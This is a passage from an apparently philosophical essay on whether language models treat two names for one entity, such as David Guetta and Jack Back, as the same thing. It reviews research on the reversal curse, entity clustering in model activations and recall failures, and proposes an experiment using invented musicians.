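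In a pilot study with an older set of questions, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. It answered 7,106 questions correctly under the article's title, but got 2,821 of these (about 40%) wrong under the other name. Of the 7,383 questions it got wrong under the title, it got only 608 (about 8%) right under the other name.

RedirectQA contains such reversals too. Pythia-12B answered incorrectly that José García Castro plays baseball, but correctly that Pepillo II, the same man, plays soccer. Some of these successes may be luck, since a model that guessed "soccer" for every unfamiliar Spanish name would often be right.

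Nishida and colleagues found that a model's accuracy with a name depended both on how often that name appeared in its training data and on how often the person or thing appeared under any name. For the less usual names, accuracy in Pythia-12B had a correlation of 0.15 with the total number of appearances under any name, after they adjusted for the name's own frequency. If the model stored what it learned under each name separately, only the name's own frequency should matter, so this result suggests that information learned under one name is partly available under others. But the correlation is weak, and facts about famous people may also be easier to guess.

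The researchers also asked Pythia-12B whether two names went together, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and 29% of the false ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two. A small model with no training in answering questions may do badly on yes-or-no questions even when it has learned the relevant facts. Still, the result makes it plausible that Pythia hadn't learned that Jack Back is David Guetta. Nadia hasn't learned that the evening star is the morning star either, but she has many beliefs under both names.

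### Whether the names lead to similar activations

A model's answers don't show whether it processes two names as names of the same thing. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of GPT-2, two versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model sentences that mentioned people, places and organisations, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. Then they measured how well the activations formed clusters, one for each entity. A score of 1 means that every mention of an entity falls in its cluster and nothing else does.

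Researchers tested language models on two kinds of difficulty with names. In the first, one name can stand for several things, as "Georgia" stands for a country and an American state, and the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9. In the second, one thing can have several names, as the same rugby team is both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", and the models scored lower, roughly 0.66 to 0.8.

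The clusters form as the model processes the sentence. These are the scores for Llama-2 7B:

| What makes the names difficult | Layer 0 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One name for several things | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Several names for one thing | 0.30 | 0.81 |

When one thing had several names, the scores fell again at layers 16 and 32. Sakata and colleagues suggest that by then the model is preparing to predict the next word, which may interfere with keeping entities apart. Scores were also lower when the names had few letters in common. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on such cases, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also been called "Taugrés".

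These scores look better than the results on RedirectQA, but the sentences may explain part of the difference. Two sentences about Spanish basketball share a lot of context whatever they call the team, and the models read each sentence twice, so the activations at the second mention could reflect the whole sentence. A RedirectQA question such as "What is Jack Back's occupation?" provides almost no context. Sakata and colleagues also reduced the activations to 20 dimensions by looking for the directions that best separate entities. The clusters are therefore good evidence for the information condition, but not by themselves for the use condition.

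Two names can also fall in the same cluster without producing the same activations. A model could have two nearby points for one planet, just as Nadia's two symbols for Venus stay distinct after she learns that both refer to it.

### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a language model trained on a fact in one direction often can't produce it in the other, and called this the "reversal curse". A model that has learned that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone may fail to complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Other examples involve two ways of identifying a single person. In one invented fact, Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*. A model trained on that sentence can answer a question about Daphne Barrington, but may be unable to name the film's director.

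Next-token prediction helps explain this, since a model trained on the sentence about Barrington learns to get from her name to the film, but not from the film to her name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that when a model trains only on facts in the forward direction, the weights needed to store the reverse facts stay at zero.

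Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose a deeper explanation. Someone who reads about the city that held the 2024 Olympics, and later about the centre of the French Revolution, connects both to one concept of Paris. Wang and Sun suspect that transformers, the networks behind most language models, often fail to do this. A representation of Mary Stone forms in the lower layers when she is the subject of a sentence, and another forms in the upper layers when she is the answer the model has to predict. If nothing binds the two, the model can't treat them as representations of one woman.

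To test this, Wang and Sun trained small transformers on invented facts. The models saw some facts in both directions, so that they could learn how reversal works, and others in only one direction. Wang and Sun then tested whether the models could produce the one-directional facts in reverse. In one version, the facts contained no names, and each entity had a single vector of its own wherever it appeared in the input. The models did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. (This measure is the average of scores that are 1 when the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 when it ranks it second, and so on.) When each entity instead had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0%, however many layers the models had.

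They identify a second difficulty, which arises when names overlap. Suppose a layer forms the representations *a* and *b* of two people from the hidden activations α and β, using shared weights. If *L* is the model's loss and η is the size of a training step, one step changes *a* by:

> Δ*a* = −η‖α‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − η(α·β) ∂*L*/∂*b*

The first term is the correction for *a*. The second is a correction meant for *b*, and it disappears only if the two patterns of activation don't overlap (α·β = 0). If ‖α‖² is 1 and α·β is 0.3, 30% of the correction for Mary Stone also changes the model's representation of Mary Smith.

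Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts representations of concepts instead of words, so that a concept has the same representation whether it is the subject or the answer. This model learned to reverse facts, but it got worse as they added layers or made names overlap more. When each first name or surname belonged to 20 entities, some of the deeper models scored almost zero. Adding a memory layer that in effect gives every name its own slot helped a great deal. It didn't help an ordinary transformer, which suggests that separating different people is useful only once the model can connect the two representations of each person.

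This is good evidence about small models trained on artificial facts. It doesn't solve the Jack Back case, because the memory layer relies on every name belonging to a different entity. A network built this way would start out making Nadia's mistake of treating two names for one entity as names for two. Wang and Sun acknowledge that learning would be harder if two names meant the same thing.

A model can also pass the reversal test without a unified representation of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in words missing from any part of a sentence. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy on reverse questions from about zero to 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B. When they never hid the name that came first during training, accuracy went back to zero.

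But the activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. If the models had a standard way of getting from one to the other, a linear probe should have been able to use the difference between their activations to tell such a pair from two separate facts, but often it couldn't. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries, although they can't rule out a more complicated, non-linear connection.

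### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

Someone who can recite the alphabet may have to think to say which letter comes before Q. They know the order but have learned to use it in one direction. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that many factual errors by language models are also failures of recall. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

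Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage of the article that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Reverse questions were harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction, and 74% when asked in reverse.

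This gap disappeared when Calderon and colleagues gave the models a choice of answers. Nine of the models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering also reduced the gap, from 9 percentage points to 2. The researchers conclude that the models have the association in both directions but can't always recall it.

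The results don't quite show that. Suppose the question is which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club, and one of the options is Oasis. A model that can recall the Boardwalk when given Oasis, but not the reverse, can check each band in turn and choose the one that fits. A model that reasons before answering can think of some bands and check them in the same way. These results are good evidence that the fact is stored somewhere, but a single association from the band to the club could explain them.

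Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, give a clearer sense to the idea that a fact is stored but hard to reach. They study models that fill in blanks in any order. In a version with one layer, the support that a word *B* at position *j* gives to the answer *A* at position *i* is a product:

> support for *A* = α<sub>*ij*</sub> × *Y*<sub>*AB*</sub>

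*Y* is how strongly *B* suggests *A*, regardless of their order, and α is the attention weight on *B* when the model fills the blank. A model can fail because it never learned *Y*, or because α is too small for it to use what it learned. Filling the blank in "___ is Knowledge" with "Power" strengthens a *Y* that the model can reuse for "Knowledge is ___". The theorem about ordinary language models, by contrast, describes a case in which the model has stored nothing it can use to answer the reverse question.

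Failure of recall could also explain some of the results with two names. Pythia-12B could produce Guetta's occupation, so the problem was getting from "Jack Back" to Guetta. But Calderon and colleagues varied the direction and wording of their questions, not the names, and changes in wording alone had no significant effect. Missing information is also a more likely explanation in small models. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts they tested, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. Most models in RedirectQA have 27 billion parameters or fewer. Failure of recall would be a more convincing explanation in a frontier model that has stored nearly everything about Guetta, including his other name.

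### Understanding what other people believe

A woman may want to meet her neighbour Yuri Gagarin but not the first person in space, if she doesn't know they are the same man. A listener who knows this can still understand a report of her wishes, just as an astronomer who knows there is only one Venus can describe Nadia's beliefs.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, examined whether GPT-2-XL and BERT-large represent that substitution fails in such reports. They made pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a name or a description of the same thing. Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" roughly preserves the meaning of "He speaks Lao", but replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with a description of him does not preserve the meaning of "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". They trained a probe to tell from the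 models' activations which pairs were equivalent.

The probe was right every time, but it could have succeeded just by detecting verbs such as "wants". So Wu and colleagues put both kinds of clause into every sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin." The answer then depended on which clause contained the swap, and the probe's accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, against 50% for guessing. Comparing the activations for the two sentences directly, without a probe, also gave no evidence that the models drew the distinction.

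These were the largest models in their families, with 1.5 billion and 340 million parameters, but they are very small by current standards. The test also used one vector or an average for each sentence, so the models might have encoded the information in some other form.

Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, makes the much stronger claim that neural networks are "purely extensional". This would mean that they can represent what a term stands for but not the different ways of presenting it. Saba supports this with examples of bad inferences. Given that Mary told her friends about Madrid and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, a model concluded that she told them about the capital of Spain. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) has a similar example, a sentence in which someone sees Mary teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16. When asked, a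 model said that "SQRT(256)" could replace "16" in this sentence.

The second answer is a clear mistake, since Mary probably wasn't teaching him about square roots. The first is less clearly wrong, because on one reading she did tell them about the capital of Spain, even if she never called it that. A few mistakes by models from 2023 and 2024 can't establish a limit on all neural networks.

The argument from architecture is weaker still. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* argues that neural networks can't represent anything beyond what a term stands for, because they process only numbers. But a network can use different numbers for "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain". RedirectQA even suggests that models can distinguish between names when they shouldn't. Pythia-12B gave different answers for "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" when the answer should have been the same, whereas a purely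 extensional system would treat the two names alike.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested another aspect of reasoning about belief with 13,000 questions about the differences between belief, knowledge and fact. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that all 24 models had systematic trouble with false beliefs introduced by "I believe that". The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Models have progressed faster on tests of whether they can track who knows what in a conversation. According to *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, newer models did substantially better when one such test from 2023 was run again.

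Neither kind of test covers whether two names for one thing are interchangeable in a belief report. Wu and colleagues and Saba tested this only on models that are now at least two years old, so their results are weak evidence of what a frontier model can do in late 2026.

### Whether different answers amount to different aspects

Suppose a dentist's computer lists one patient twice, under her maiden name and her married name, with a different address for each. Few people would say that the computer thinks of her in two ways. Pythia's answers about Guetta could be like this. Each theory of content gives a different account of what more a model would need in order to think of one object in two ways.

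On an indication-based account, what an activation represents depends on what it reliably occurs with. The names "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" occur in different texts, so it is easy to find activations that indicate one and not the other. But these activations might represent only the names. For the activations for both names to represent Guetta, each would have to carry the information that the text is about him. The clusters that Sakata and colleagues found suggest that this happens with many names, at least when the rest of the sentence helps identify the referent. If it happens here, both activations have the same content on this view, and "actor" is an error in how the model uses that content.

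On a functional-role account, the different answers are already a difference in role. But Pythia-12B also answered "baseball player" for Stan Coveleski and "actor" for the misspelling "Stan Covaleski", and it would be absurd to conclude that the misspelling creates a new way of thinking about him. A better test is whether the model can combine what it has learned under two names without being told that they belong to the same person. We would expect the failure with Jack Back if Pythia had two unconnected representations of Guetta, but also if it had no representation of him under "Jack Back".

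A two-factor theorist can add that a name's history fixes whom it refers to. If a model's words refer at all, "Jack Back is an actor" is then a false statement about Guetta, even if the model associates no other information with that name. The two names would refer to the same person, but the model has two ways of presenting him only if "Jack Back" also has a role of its own, for instance in inferences about the music he releases under that name.

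Searle would reject all these tests, since he denies that behaviour can ever settle which aspect a state has.

### An experiment with invented musicians

Researchers could distinguish the other readings by controlling what a model learns under each name. Suppose they invent 1,000 musicians, each with a legal name and a stage name, and train an existing model on articles about them. One is Hanne Brekke, who performs as Tin Parade. Articles under either name give her birthplace as Bergen. Only those under her legal name mention that she has a twin brother, and only those under her stage name mention that she plays the harp. For half of the musicians, other articles state that the two names belong to one person, with the names in both orders so that the reversal curse doesn't interfere.

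The researchers then train the model on the correction "Hanne Brekke was born in Turku, not Bergen," which uses only the legal name. An edit can change a model's response to certain words and little else, so they check that the model now answers "Turku" when asked where Hanne Brekke was born and "Finland" when asked for her country of birth. Finally, they ask which of four towns Tin Parade was born in, without letting the model reason first.

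| What the model has | Most likely answer for Tin Parade |
|---|---|
| One representation that both names bring up | Turku |
| One representation that the stage name often fails to bring up | Turku more often than any other town, and otherwise a guess |
| Two representations, one for each name | Bergen |
| No information under the stage name | Each town about a quarter of the time |

If the model was never trained on text saying that the names belong to one person, a sensible person in its position would also answer "Bergen". These musicians show what a real Frege case looks like in this model. The other half, whose identity the articles did state, are more interesting. If the model still answers "Bergen" when it must respond immediately, but "Turku" when it can reason first, it probably has two representations and can use the identity to connect them, like Nadia after she talks to the astronomer.

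The researchers could also test whether the two representations work together as hers do. They could choose a musician whose identity the articles didn't state, tell the model in the prompt that Tin Parade is Hanne Brekke, and ask whether she is a harpist with a twin brother. To answer correctly for the right reason, the model has to combine facts it learned under the two names. It should do worse if the prompt omits the identity or links Tin Parade to a different musician.

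Probes could then help decide between indication-based and functional-role accounts. Suppose the activations for both names carry the information that the names belong to the same woman, but the model still gives her old birthplace under one name and her new one under the other. On an indication account, both states would represent the same person, and the difference between them would lie in how the model uses each. If the activations carry no common information about who she is, indication alone could explain the difference, but it would be harder to explain why both states represent Hanne Brekke.

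The researchers would need a large model that they could train and inspect. With a small one, they might only find out that it hadn't learned the facts.
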